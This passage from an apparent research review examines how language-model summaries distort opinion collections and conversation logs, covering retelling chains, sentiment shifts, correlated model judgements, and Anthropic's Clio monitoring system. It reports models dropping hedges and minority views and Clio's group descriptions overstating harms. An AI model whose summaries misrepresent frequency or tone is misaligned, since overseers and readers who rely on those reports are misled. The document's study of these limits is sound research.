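The choice of standard can also change how methods compare. Thakur and colleagues had five models judge answers written from different selections of reviews. In one comparison, they told the models to choose the answer that better matched the real proportions, and described giving equal weight to a 10% minority and a 70% majority as "MISLEADING". Answers from WARP, their method for proportional selection, beat those from ordinary retrieval 34% of the time, while answers from a method that selects for variety did so 26% of the time. In the other comparison, they told the models to choose the answer that covered more distinct viewpoints,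 even if it was less proportional. The figures were then 38% and 35%, so WARP's lead shrank from eight points to three.

### When lower coverage is a fault

Summaries inevitably omit some rare views. A summary with room for ten points can't include 108 unrelated ones, and most readers who want to know how AI has changed people's lives don't need the kombucha example.

When people share a rare view, however, a summary can give it proportional space. If 100 of 1,000 people object to a policy for the same reason, their share of a ten-sentence summary is one sentence, which can cover all of them. A proportional summary must therefore include that sentence, and leaving it out is a fault under all three standards.

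The goal of covering as many people as possible on average can justify leaving out a minority view. A summary with that goal would list the ten most common arguments. If supporters of a policy had made all ten, the summary would omit the opponents' arguments, even if opponents were a tenth of the public. So a model can get a good average score for representing people while leaving one side unrepresented.

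Research on voting offers a way to decide which groups are large enough to need a place. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, discuss a rule called justified representation. If n people take part and the summary has room for k opinions, the rule protects any group of at least

n / k

people who all approve of the same opinion. At least one member of the group must approve of something in the selection. With 1,000 people and ten places, the threshold is 100 people, so a 10% view just qualifies. A 2% view would need a summary with 50 places.

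The protection is weak, because it is satisfied if just one member approves of a different opinion. A stricter version assigns about the same number of people to each selected opinion. Hafid and colleagues tested selection methods on real consultations and found that none was best by every democratic criterion. These rules apply to choosing existing comments, so a model that writes its own summary would need some other check.

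DeliberationBank can't show how much of the lower coverage was avoidable. Its outliers are by design unlike their neighbours, so many probably held views that a short summary had to leave out. The self-described minorities may include people who were merely unsure as well as people who shared an unpopular position. The study also has no human-written summaries of the same opinions to show how large a gap to expect from a careful writer. It is good evidence that unusual opinions get less coverage, but much weaker evidence that models treat organized or widely shared dissent unfairly.

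Frequency prompts, belief-level aggregation and WARP all try to control how a summary handles different opinions, but someone still has to decide what the right balance is and what counts as one opinion. Models differ a great deal on the second question. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. All four identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 93% to 96% accuracy on average, but GPT-5.4 sorted the comments into an average of 237 themes, Gemini 3.1 Pro into 232, Llama 3.3 70B into 162 and Mistral Medium into 137.

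Some of the extra themes may be different names for the same argument. But broad themes can merge a distinct objection into a more common one, and narrow themes can split a view found in 10% of comments into five views of 2% each, each too small to seem worth mentioning. A person labelled 40 of the comments, then revised the labels after seeing the models' versions. The revisions often introduced framings that none of the four models had produced. Najera and colleagues suggest using disagreements between models to decide which comments people should read, but this can't reveal an argument that every model has missed in the same way.

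## Which content survives summarizing: vivid, emotional and unusual material

Studies of opinion summaries measure whose views a model covers, but they don't usually test whether a vivid or alarming view gets more space than an equally common dull one. Some of the most direct evidence on what models keep comes from studies in which a model retells a single text.

### Chains of retellings

In a transmission chain, as in the game of telephone, one person reads a text and retells it, the next person gets only that retelling, and so on. Psychologists have used these chains since the 1930s to find out which details people keep. In a 2023 PNAS study, Acerbi and Stubbersfield replaced the people with a language model. The model tended to keep the same kinds of content as people do, including negative, threatening and stereotype-consistent details. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač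 and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a negativity bias that affected both what models preserved and what they added. It also cites a study that found a strong bias towards factual information, which human chains don't show.

The 2023 result supports the idea that models favour striking content, but it is old by the standards of the field. Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 retellings with six models, the newest of which was GPT-4o-mini. They measured the tone of whole texts instead of tracking which details survived. For each property, such as how positive or how toxic a text was, they fitted a line:

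final value = I + s × initial value

A slope s of 1 means that texts stay as different as they were at the start, and a slope of 0 means that they all end up the same. The pull towards a common value was stronger for toxicity than for length. It was also stronger with loose instructions, such as "take inspiration from this text", than when the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. Summarizing is closer to rephrasing, so the pull may be weaker in summaries than in these chains.

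### A news story after 100 retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and longer chains of 100 steps. They ran 100 chains for each text. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received only the previous text and an instruction to pass on the important parts to the next AI agent. A final copy then rewrote the result for a human reader.

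One text was an invented 195-word news story about a city spending $4.7 million on its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 facts in it. After 100 retellings, about 50 words and 8.8 facts remained on average. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 retellings, and rewriting the text for a human reader restored almost nothing.

| Type of fact | Number in the story | Survival after 100 retellings |
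|---|---|---|
| Place name | 1 | 100% |
| Organization name | 1 | 50% |
| Money and other quantities | 4 | 50% or more |
| People's names | 3 | 25% to 50% |
| Dates | 4 | 35% |
| Vote count | 1 | 30% |
| Percentages, quotations, claims, hedges and durations | 12 | under 25% |

Few people would pass a summary through a model 100 times, so the early steps matter more. Half of the hedges and claims disappeared at the first retelling, and half of each other type in the bottom row had disappeared by the third. Hierarchical merging often involves two or three rounds, enough for losses like these. The result also fits Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that models drop the limits on scientific claims.

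The story included a survey in which 62% of residents supported the renovation, 27% opposed it and 11% were undecided. Percentages as a group survived poorly, but the figure for supporters seems to have been an exception. When people read the final version and answered questions about it, 88% gave the right figure for support, but only 1% could name the councilman who had voted against the project. Details about the opposition weren't the only ones dropped, since only 2% knew how many jobs the project was expected to create.

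### Arguments and emotions

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested texts that each contained four arguments about a policy, two strong and two weak. The strong ones were considerations that people readily raise, such as physical safety when a controversial speaker visits a university. The weak ones, such as the university's reputation, were reasonable but less likely to come to mind. After 100 retellings, 25% of the key ideas in the strong arguments remained, and 14% of those in the weak ones.

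Competition between the arguments seems to have caused much of this gap. When the model retold the reputation argument alone, 38% of its key ideas survived, but only 15% did when the other three arguments were in the same text. For the safety argument, the figures were 28% and 29%. So the model dropped more of the less obvious arguments when the text included others, which is reminiscent of the availability heuristic. However, the strong arguments were also meant to be more persuasive, so keeping them isn't necessarily a bias.

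The same results also bear on whether threats are more likely to survive summarizing. The safety argument, which is about danger, survived about as well as the text's other strong argument, which is about free speech (29% and 27%). This is only one pair of arguments, but it shows no sign of the preference for threats that the 2023 study found. However, readers of the summaries rated safety as slightly more important than readers of the original did (4.43 versus 4.00 on a five-point scale).

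Emotional language faded with repeated retelling. The researchers wrote five versions of a social media post about changing jobs, from flat to extremely excited, and a model rated their emotional intensity on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 100 retellings, the most intense version fell from 6.75 to 3.65, and the next most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50. When all five posts were combined in one text, a very small collection, the most emotional passage fell from 6.85 to 2.51.

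In another test, each post expressed a different emotion. The table shows how often a model still identified the original emotion as the main one.

| Emotion | After 100 retellings | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety and anger lasted through 100 retellings between models, then often disappeared in the one step that addressed a person. Most of the anxious posts became hopeful. This is worrying for summaries of complaints, since their readers are usually people. But all the posts were about someone starting a new job in a new city, which is easier to present hopefully than a deleted database would be.

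Other writing tasks show a similar flattening. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays about whether money leads to happiness and found that the share that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among those who had no access to one.

### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each type of text and had them read either the original or the final version in the chain. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold one. The two groups' support for the project didn't differ significantly. For the text about the campus speaker, agreement that it presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 on a seven-point scale, so readers could tell something was wrong.

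According to the paper's abstract, people found the retold content more credible. That result comes from a test with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, written to range from extremely hedged to extremely assertive, including one in which the conclusion was called a "mathematical fact". The chains pulled all ten towards moderate confidence. The difference in assertiveness between the five more hedged texts and the five more assertive ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25 on a ten-point scale, a slope of about 0.08 in the formula above. Because the originals included such extreme texts, it isn't surprising that people trusted the moderate versions more. The gain in credibility might be much smaller with ordinary reviews or transcripts.

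### Choosing a topic and choosing a tone

Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that a model kept negative content, while Ghafouri and Ferrara found that a model toned it down. Both can be true, because a model can mention negative content and still describe it mildly. Suppose that in one of 1,000 transcripts an agent deletes a customer's database and the customer is furious. A model might open its summary with this transcript and call it "a data-loss incident affecting one user's project". The summary would then give a lot of emphasis to a single incident while leaving out the customer's anger.

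For a reader who wants to know what is typical, a summary's choice of topic matters more than its tone. Calm wording doesn't make an incident seem rarer, and could even make it sound routine. Deployed systems may combine calm wording with a focus on striking incidents, since Anthropic has found that its models' descriptions of groups of conversations stress the worst cases.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The five posts of different intensity all reported the same facts, so a model that toned down the most excited one wasn't leaving out a topic. The studies also used models from different companies, about three years apart, so changes in training, rather than a distinction between topic and tone, could explain the different results.

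Retelling also doesn't test the main difficulty of summarizing a collection, which is conveying how common each thing is. Each fact appeared only once in the library story, so the model had no frequencies to preserve or distort. The chains suggest which kinds of detail a model tends to drop from a text, but not whether it would describe 20 furious customers out of 1,000 as "many customers" or omit them.

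### Changes of sentiment in product reviews

A change in tone can affect what people do. The study of product reviews and news interviews discussed earlier, which found a changed sentiment in 22% of summaries, has since appeared in a longer version with a new title. For this version, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, added two newer models, and the average rose to 26%. The share of summaries that leaned on the start of the text rose from 6% to 10%. The figures that Alessa and colleagues gave to the paper's reviewers show that the two added models account for the whole increase:

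| | Average of four older models | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, changed sentiment | 20% | 28% | 27% |
| Interviews, changed sentiment | 24% | 46% | 42% |
| Reviews, leaned on the start | 7% | 20% | 24% |
| Interviews, leaned on the start | 5% | 13% | 18% |

So the newer models did worse on both measures, although Qwen3-4B is small and neither was among the leading models even in 2025. The comparison may also be inexact, because the first version of the paper describes the product reviews as a random sample, while the researchers later told peer reviewers that they had chosen the 1,000 longest.

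Both measures are rough. To measure sentiment, GPT-4o-mini labelled each text and its summary as positive, negative or neutral. In a check on 500 product reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If 8% of its labels are wrong, and its mistakes on a review and on the summary are unrelated, then about

1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%

of perfectly faithful summaries would seem to have changed. The real number of false alarms is probably lower, because the model may misread a review and its summary in the same way. But three of the four older models had rates of only 14.5% to 16% on reviews, so part of what the study found there could be labelling error.

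For the other measure, the researchers split each text into thirds and compared the embedding of each third with the summary's. They counted a summary as favoring the start if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. With product reviews, the average difference was about 0.02 for the older models and 0.03 for the newer ones, so a modest increase put many more summaries over the threshold. Reviewers may also state their verdict in the opening lines, which a good summary would then resemble.

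When summaries changed the sentiment of the source, the most common change was toward neutral, so the results don't suggest that models generally amplify bad news. Alessa and colleagues broke down the older models' results and found that 9% to 13% of interview summaries turned negative text neutral, while 7% to 9% turned neutral text negative. With product reviews, models mostly turned positive texts into neutral ones. This loss of strong feeling agrees with the retelling chains.

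### The purchase experiment

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* then describes an experiment testing whether a wrong sentiment affects what people buy. In it, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

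The difference is 32 percentage points, an increase of about 62% over the original rate, although the university and the paper both report it as people being 32% more likely to buy.

The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a typical summary, because the researchers chose cases in which a model had turned a negative or neutral review into a positive summary. Such changes occurred in only about 4% of the older models' summaries of product reviews. Changes from positive to neutral were more common, and would presumably make people less likely to buy.

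According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers of each product. Choosing at random would produce a rate of about 50%, so the 52% doesn't show that half of them wanted a product with a bad review.

One of the paper's reviewers objected that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. The researchers replied that nobody could write summaries by hand at the scale companies use models, so the relevant question is whether the models' errors are acceptable. That is fair for a company deciding whether to use a model, but it leaves open whether the errors come from language models in particular or from shortening text in general. The experiment does show that a summary with the wrong sentiment can change people's choices, at least when the error is large and they have little other information.

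### Models agree with each other about what matters

Asking a second model to check one model's choice of highlights only helps if the two don't tend to pick the same material. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and people picked out of 120 web documents. The people had highlighted passages for their own reasons on a highlighting website, usually without seeing one another's highlights. The 18 models ranked every sentence by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

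In a typical document of 70 sentences, each party's selection contained 14. Two readers had 4.1 of these in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Some overlap is inevitable, because people and models both tend to choose sentences from certain parts of a document. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap that they would expect from the position and length of the chosen sentences:

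excess agreement = (actual overlap − expected overlap) / number of sentences chosen

| Pair | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Two models from 2024 (median) | 0.056 |
| Any two of the 18 models (median) | 0.093 |
| Two models from 2026 (median) | 0.178 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 and a second attempt by GPT-5.4 | 0.272 |

For 14 sentences, a score of 0.203 means 2.8 more shared sentences than expected, and a score of 0.040 means 0.6 more. GPT-5.4's agreement with a rival company's model was about three-quarters as high as its agreement with itself. The newer models in the study agreed more, but they were also more often large and closed, so their age may not be the reason.

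The size of the gap depends on the method. The models' selections contained only their top choices, but the readers had not ranked their highlights, so the researchers drew a random subset when a reader had marked too many. When they treated the models' choices the same way, the score for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, which is still three times the score for two readers but halves the gap. The researchers also couldn't correct for the models all having the same instruction while the readers had none. Two people with a shared task might agree more than two people reading for their own purposes.

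The researchers compared sentences that only models chose with sentences that only readers chose, using 11 features such as wording and punctuation. Once they accounted for position, length and the number of comparisons, no feature clearly distinguished the two groups. None of the features directly measured how alarming or emotional a sentence was, so the study doesn't show that models prefer vivid sentences, but it could have missed such a preference.

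### Why shared preferences weaken a check

Suppose each of two models has a probability m of missing an important point, and r is the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two models each miss 20% of important points and their misses are uncorrelated, both will miss 4%. If the correlation is 0.5, both will miss 12%, so the second model catches far fewer of the first's misses than its user might expect. Likewise, if each model has a 20% chance of presenting a rare incident as typical, a correlation of 0.5 triples the chance that both do so.

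When three models all open their summaries of the same 1,000 transcripts with a deleted database, the user can't conclude that deletions are common, because all three models may tend to put that kind of incident first. Disagreement between the summaries is more informative, since it means at least one of them left out or played down something that another included.

Agreement among models isn't necessarily a problem, since they could all be right, but in this study there was no right answer. Of the 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed most with readers, at 0.047, which is about as well as readers agreed with one another. One recent model may therefore be a reasonable substitute for one more reader, but five models are probably a poor substitute for five readers, whose choices would differ much more. Four later versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 followed the same pattern. They agreed with readers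 at 0.029 to 0.042, and with the leading models already in the study at a median of 0.224.

### Separating vividness from frequency

None of these experiments varies how striking an item is separately from how common it is. The retelling chains, the product-review study and the comparison with readers all use one text at a time. A direct test would mix a few striking items into many dull ones, then change either how striking those items are or how many there are, but not both at once.

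For example, researchers could start with 1,000 uneventful transcripts and replace 2, 20 or 200 of them with runs in which the agent deletes a file. They would write two versions of each run, with the same missing file and the same existing backup. In the plain version, the user notes that the file is missing and asks for a backup. In the vivid version, the user panics and describes a ruined week. A model would then summarize each collection many times, with the transcripts in a new random order each time, and people who had read only the summary would estimate how often the agent deleted files.

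If the true share of deletions is p, the effect of vividness is the difference between readers' average estimates:

V(p) = q_vivid(p) − q_plain(p)

A positive V means that vivid wording made the deletions seem more common. Comparing each estimate with p shows whether the summary dropped or inflated them. These invented numbers show how three kinds of model would differ on the vivid version:

| Runs with a deletion | Faithful model | Model that fixes on vivid items | Model that drops rare items |
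|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | 15% | 0% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 28% | 20% |

The plain version is essential because models often miscount, so a summary could overstate how often a vivid event occurred for reasons unrelated to its vividness. If the summary overstated the number of plain deletions just as much, V would be about zero.

To test whether a summary overrepresents serious events, researchers should compare the frequencies stated in the summary, and those readers infer from it, with the frequencies in the source texts. The amount of space given to each event is a poor measure because serious events deserve more space.

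The experiment could be small and still detect a large effect. If a model mentioned the plain deletions in 50% of its summaries and the vivid ones in 80%, about 40 summaries of each version would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Detecting smaller differences or accurately estimating what readers believe would take many more.

A variation could test whether vivid examples outweigh a stated base rate. The researchers would tell the model in the input that 20 of the 1,000 runs included a deletion. If this made the summaries accurate, the problem would have been poor counting. If the summaries still presented deletions as typical, the model would be giving the vivid transcripts more weight than the stated number.

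## Deployed systems that summarize user conversations

Companies that run chatbots use language models to describe collections far larger than any in these experiments. Anthropic, which makes Claude, built a system called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to find patterns in millions of conversations without having people read them. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's design, prompts and accuracy tests. In August 2026, Anthropic published guidance for outside researchers on how the system's descriptions can mislead, which is the most direct evidence so far from a system in regular use.

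### How Clio works

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and uses a model to answer a set of questions about each one separately, so no model reads the whole collection at once. Some questions have fixed options, such as a rating from 1 to 5 of how harmful the conversation is, and ordinary code tallies the answers. Others are open-ended, such as what the user wants Claude to do, and the model answers them in a sentence or two.

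Software converts each open-ended answer into an embedding, and the k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into k groups, where k can be in the thousands. The algorithm places k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could help people who misuse Claude work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

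A second model then writes a name and a two-sentence description for each group, using 50 answers drawn at random from the group and 50 from just outside it for contrast. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few users, or merges them with others. Finally, a model sorts the remaining groups into broader categories and names those categories. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

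Clio counts conversations with ordinary code, so it avoids the errors that Bertsch and colleagues found when models count across a long input. But the count appears next to a description, and readers will take it as the number of conversations that fit the description. Suppose a group contains 400 conversations about disputes with landlords, and Claude gives reckless advice in 8 of them. If the model names the group "Reckless legal advice", readers will think this happened 400 times, which is fifty times the true number.

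### Where distortion can enter

The sample can overrepresent long conversations. For some analyses, including a comparison of languages, Tamkin and colleagues drew Claude's replies at random and kept the conversations they came from, so a conversation with 20 replies was up to 20 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one. For their main figures on how people use Claude, they sampled conversations directly, which avoids this bias.

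Clio's summaries of long conversations about several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests, and they typically kept the more harmful ones. If someone asked for a recipe, a cover letter and a way to read a partner's messages, the summary might mention only the last request. Clio also puts each conversation in a single group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic.

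Grouping can split or merge behaviours, as happened with the themes that models found in public comments. K-means may split a behaviour across groups if the model describes it in different words, or put a small topic in a group whose name doesn't mention it.

When a model names a group, a few striking conversations can have too much influence. If 2% of a group's conversations are alarming, the chance that at least one is among the 50 sampled answers is

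1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Anthropic instructs the model to choose a name that reflects most of the answers, which should help. But the name must also distinguish the group from its neighbours, and a group's most distinctive feature isn't always typical of it. If one in ten of the landlord conversations involved a threat, and none in the neighbouring groups did, a model could reasonably choose threats as the distinguishing feature.

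Clio also drops small groups, so a rare behaviour may be left out if it forms a small group of its own. If it falls inside a large group, it may instead dominate that group's description. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a rare but serious event, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### What the 2024 tests covered

Tamkin and colleagues checked several of Clio's steps by hand, using random conversations and ones that Anthropic's safety software had flagged as potentially harmful. They also ran Clio on two sets of invented conversations with known topics.

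| Test | Ordinary conversations | Potentially harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summaries of single conversations | 93% | 98% |
| Accurate group names | 99% | 96% |
| Correct topics for invented conversations | 94% | 84% |

The 94% comes from 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 topics such as financial planning. Clio summarized and grouped them, and a model then assigned each group to a topic from the researchers' list of 20. The test therefore shows that Clio can sort conversations into known topics, but not that it can identify the topics itself. In a separate run without the list, most results were sensible, but Clio put many geopolitics questions into a category that also covered fixing technology.

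The 20 topics each made up 5% of the dataset on average, so the test provides little evidence about rare topics. The lower score on harmful topics may partly be due to the test itself, because Claude did not readily write some of the conversations and some of the categories overlapped.

The researchers also reviewed 5,904 real conversations in 183 groups and found that an average of 3% didn't clearly belong in the group Clio had put them in. When the name of a group of flagged conversations was inaccurate, it was most often too vague about the harm rather than exaggerated. However, a conversation can belong in a group whose name overstates it. For example, a reviewer might agree that a slightly careless answer belongs under "Reckless legal advice" because no other group fits better.

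Another test compared Claude's and people's ratings of how harmful 200 conversations were. The rank correlation was 0.84, so Claude ranked the conversations in roughly the same order as people did. But, as with the film summaries, a correlation can't show whether Claude's ratings were too high overall.

Apart from these ratings, the tests were about topics. It is usually clear whether a conversation is about Python, but much less clear whether Claude flattered the user or the user felt lonely. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures in support of groups based on Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, because the 2024 paper didn't validate such groups. The figures don't apply to Anthropic's own use of Clio to judge emotions either. In a study that started with about 4.5 million conversations,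 Anthropic reported that users' sentiment typically became more positive when they talked to Claude for advice, coaching or companionship.

### Anthropic's guidance on reading the descriptions

According to the guidance, names and descriptions tend to emphasize the most concerning conversations in a group, so the group can sound worse than the typical conversation in it. As examples of inflated wording, Anthropic says that legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", agreeing with the user "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence".

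Anthropic attributes the problem to both its prompts and Claude. The prompts include an instruction not to hesitate to describe harmful topics, and another that names which clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". In the 2024 prompts, that preference applies only to the broader categories. For individual groups, the instructions are to be specific about harm but assume neither good nor bad faith. Claude also tends to name a problem, however minor, when asked to describe harms, and the group's description can amplify this.

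The guidance doesn't separate the effect of the prompt's wording from that of Claude's own tendencies. Anthropic could do so by having Claude name the same groups with and without the prompt's preference for harmful-sounding names. If the wording explains most of the exaggeration, editing the prompt would fix most of it. If Claude's own tendencies explain it, other tools that use a model to describe a collection, including those for reading AI agents' transcripts, may exaggerate too.

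The way a researcher words a question can also lead Clio to report problems that didn't occur. If someone asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one, including those where it behaved well. Clio will then group the faults, and every conversation will appear to have had a problem. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical question about users' attitudes to running. If a user asks for book recommendations, Claude might infer that the user dislikes running and prefers to sit still.

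Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from questions that force Claude to name a problem every time. The remedy is to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to first pick out the relevant conversations with a separate classifier.

Group sizes are also unreliable, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. If a group about loneliness contained 2,000 conversations in one run and 3,000 in the next, the change might come entirely from how Clio grouped the conversations. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure prevalence with fixed categories, then use open-ended groups to see what each category contains.

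The guidance is good evidence that exaggeration happens, since Anthropic runs the system and its staff read every description from three large studies. But it gives no figures for how often or how much the descriptions exaggerate. Anthropic also has an interest in readers discounting the alarming descriptions, as the guidance encourages them to do, because many are about its own product. Outsiders can't check whether a description was unfair, because Anthropic has released the descriptions but not the conversations.

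### The pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic wrote the guidance for a pilot in which three groups ran their own studies: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai, while METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

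The researchers wrote the questions but saw only the tallies, descriptions and group sizes. Anthropic found that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. For example, researchers can't tell from a group name like "Claude dismissed the user's concerns" whether Claude was rude or just changed the subject.

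Anthropic's researchers handle this by revising their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations between people and older ChatGPT models, where they could compare the answers with the conversations themselves.

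People in WildChat use chatbots more casually and creatively than people on Claude.ai. Tamkin and colleagues had already found that many WildChat users wanted prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories for Claude conversations. For example, asking whether the assistant disagreed with the user might work well for image prompts, where disagreement is rare and obvious, but badly for contract advice, where Claude may add a mild caveat to almost everything.

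Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a wording mistake had led to misleading descriptions. It hasn't published the question. Staff who read every description have a good chance of noticing an absurd one, but a plausible error is much harder to notice.

In each study, Anthropic's review also redacted or removed 2% to 3% of the open-ended groups, covering 3% to 4% of conversations, because they described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic told the researchers why, so they at least knew that some material was missing.

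### Fixed categories in the Stanford study

The Stanford study, reported in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), avoided many of these problems. Ten of its 15 questions had fixed categories or a numerical scale. Five of the six with named categories let Claude answer "not applicable", and for several questions a yes-or-no screening question filtered out irrelevant conversations. The researchers also extended some scales from five points to six to discourage the model from choosing the middle value by default.

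To check the model's labels, the researchers labelled just ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question. Only 56% of the model's labels matched theirs at first, so they reworded the questions until all the labels matched. Ten out of ten would be weak evidence even without the rewording, since a model that is right 74% of the time would manage it about once in 20 tries. It is weaker still because they fitted the questions to those same conversations. They also had no way to check the labels on Claude data.

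The model gave consistent answers to two questions about stakes. Its answers about how much was at stake in each task imply that about 7.9% of all conversations were high-stakes, and its answers to a separate yes-or-no question put the share at 7.8%. This is a limited check, because the model could have made the same mistakes both times.

Fixed categories can still give a misleading impression. The study found friction in 49.7% of conversations, but Claude wasn't necessarily at fault in all of them. The screening question covered misunderstandings, unmet expectations and repeated requests for clarification, as well as wrong answers and failed attempts. Hallucination by Claude was the main source of friction in only 8.3% of the conversations with friction, or about 4% of all conversations. That figure is approximate because it comes from the sizes of open-ended groups.

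The name of a fixed category can also be stronger than its definition. The study classified users as "blunt" in 81.5% of conversations, but its definition covers any request made without softening language or acknowledgement of Claude's answers. Someone who types "convert this table to a spreadsheet" and leaves after getting the result would count as blunt.

People introduced some of the inflation when they described the model's results. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the tasks they could assess were consequential or high-stakes, meaning that mistakes could affect other people or be hard to undo. But 34% of conversations had no task they could assess, so the share of all conversations was about 37%. Anthropic's post about the pilot gives the share as over half of Claude conversations. Similarly, the paper's abstract reports that Claude taught the user something in 67% of conversations,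 but that figure covers only the 175,000 conversations in which the user was trying to learn. The share of all 249,834 conversations was 47%.

### OpenAI's approach and its limits

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. A model assigned each message to fixed categories, including 24 topics, and the results were counts of those assignments. The model did not have to describe any group of messages, so there were no descriptions that could exaggerate what a group contained.

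However, the researchers didn't read users' messages, as OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* explains, so they couldn't check the labels against their own data either and used WildChat instead. Thoughtful Technologist's critical review, *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that they compared the model's labels with people's on only 149 conversations, and that the people often disagreed with one another. A sample that small provides little evidence about rare uses.

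Broad categories can also hide rare uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study of donated ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reused OpenAI's 24 topics. Its example of a broad topic is "Seeking Information", which covers questions about symptoms, celebrities and the law. The researchers therefore also used software to group the conversations without fixed categories, and these groups revealed uses specific to one country. The two methods made up for each other's weaknesses, much as Anthropic recommends.

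Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Calliope*, describe a Google system that creates categories from the data without grouping embeddings. A model extracts keywords from each document, and code counts them. A model then proposes topics from a list of the most common keywords and their frequencies, and assigns each document to a topic, or to none if none fits. The model can therefore take keyword frequency into account when it proposes topics. But rare keywords may never make the list, so this design seems more likely to miss rare topics than to overstate how common they are.

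In one test in the Calliope paper, a model matches a few conversations to the right description from a set. This usefully checks whether descriptions are distinctive, but an exaggerated description can pass if it fits its own group better than the other descriptions do.

### How accurate are judgements about behaviour?

Researchers who can read the conversations can measure how hard they are to classify. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), two human reviewers classified conversations by the part of life they concerned, without seeing the model's labels. Agreement among the two reviewers and the model was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with one of the reviewers more often than the reviewers agreed with each other.

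*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) covers more subjective questions, such as whether people treated ChatGPT as if it were human. Two annotators agreed 83.8% of the time on average, and GPT-4o matched the final human label 76.8% of the time. Its error rate of nearly one in four is far higher than Clio's 6% for topics, though GPT-4o is an old model. Part of the difficulty is that the right answer is uncertain. The annotators disagreed about roughly one conversation in six, so the true prevalence depends on whose judgement is used.

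Anthropic has reported better results for some judgements about behaviour. According to theslowai, the company's study of disempowerment (how relying on AI can weaken people's control over their own decisions) used classifiers whose labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time. But a high match rate can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. If 2% of conversations show the behaviour, a classifier that never reports it will match the human labels 98% of the time.

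Automatic records can sometimes replace human readers to check a model's labels. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify each session by its main purpose and compared the results with logs of code changes. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or modifying code did include such changes. This method protects privacy and tests the labels on real data, but it works only for things that logs record, which don't include flattery or loneliness.

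### The case for finding too much

A preference for alarming descriptions makes more sense when the goal is to catch abuse. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio favours recall (the share of real cases that a tool finds) over precision (the share of its reports that are real).

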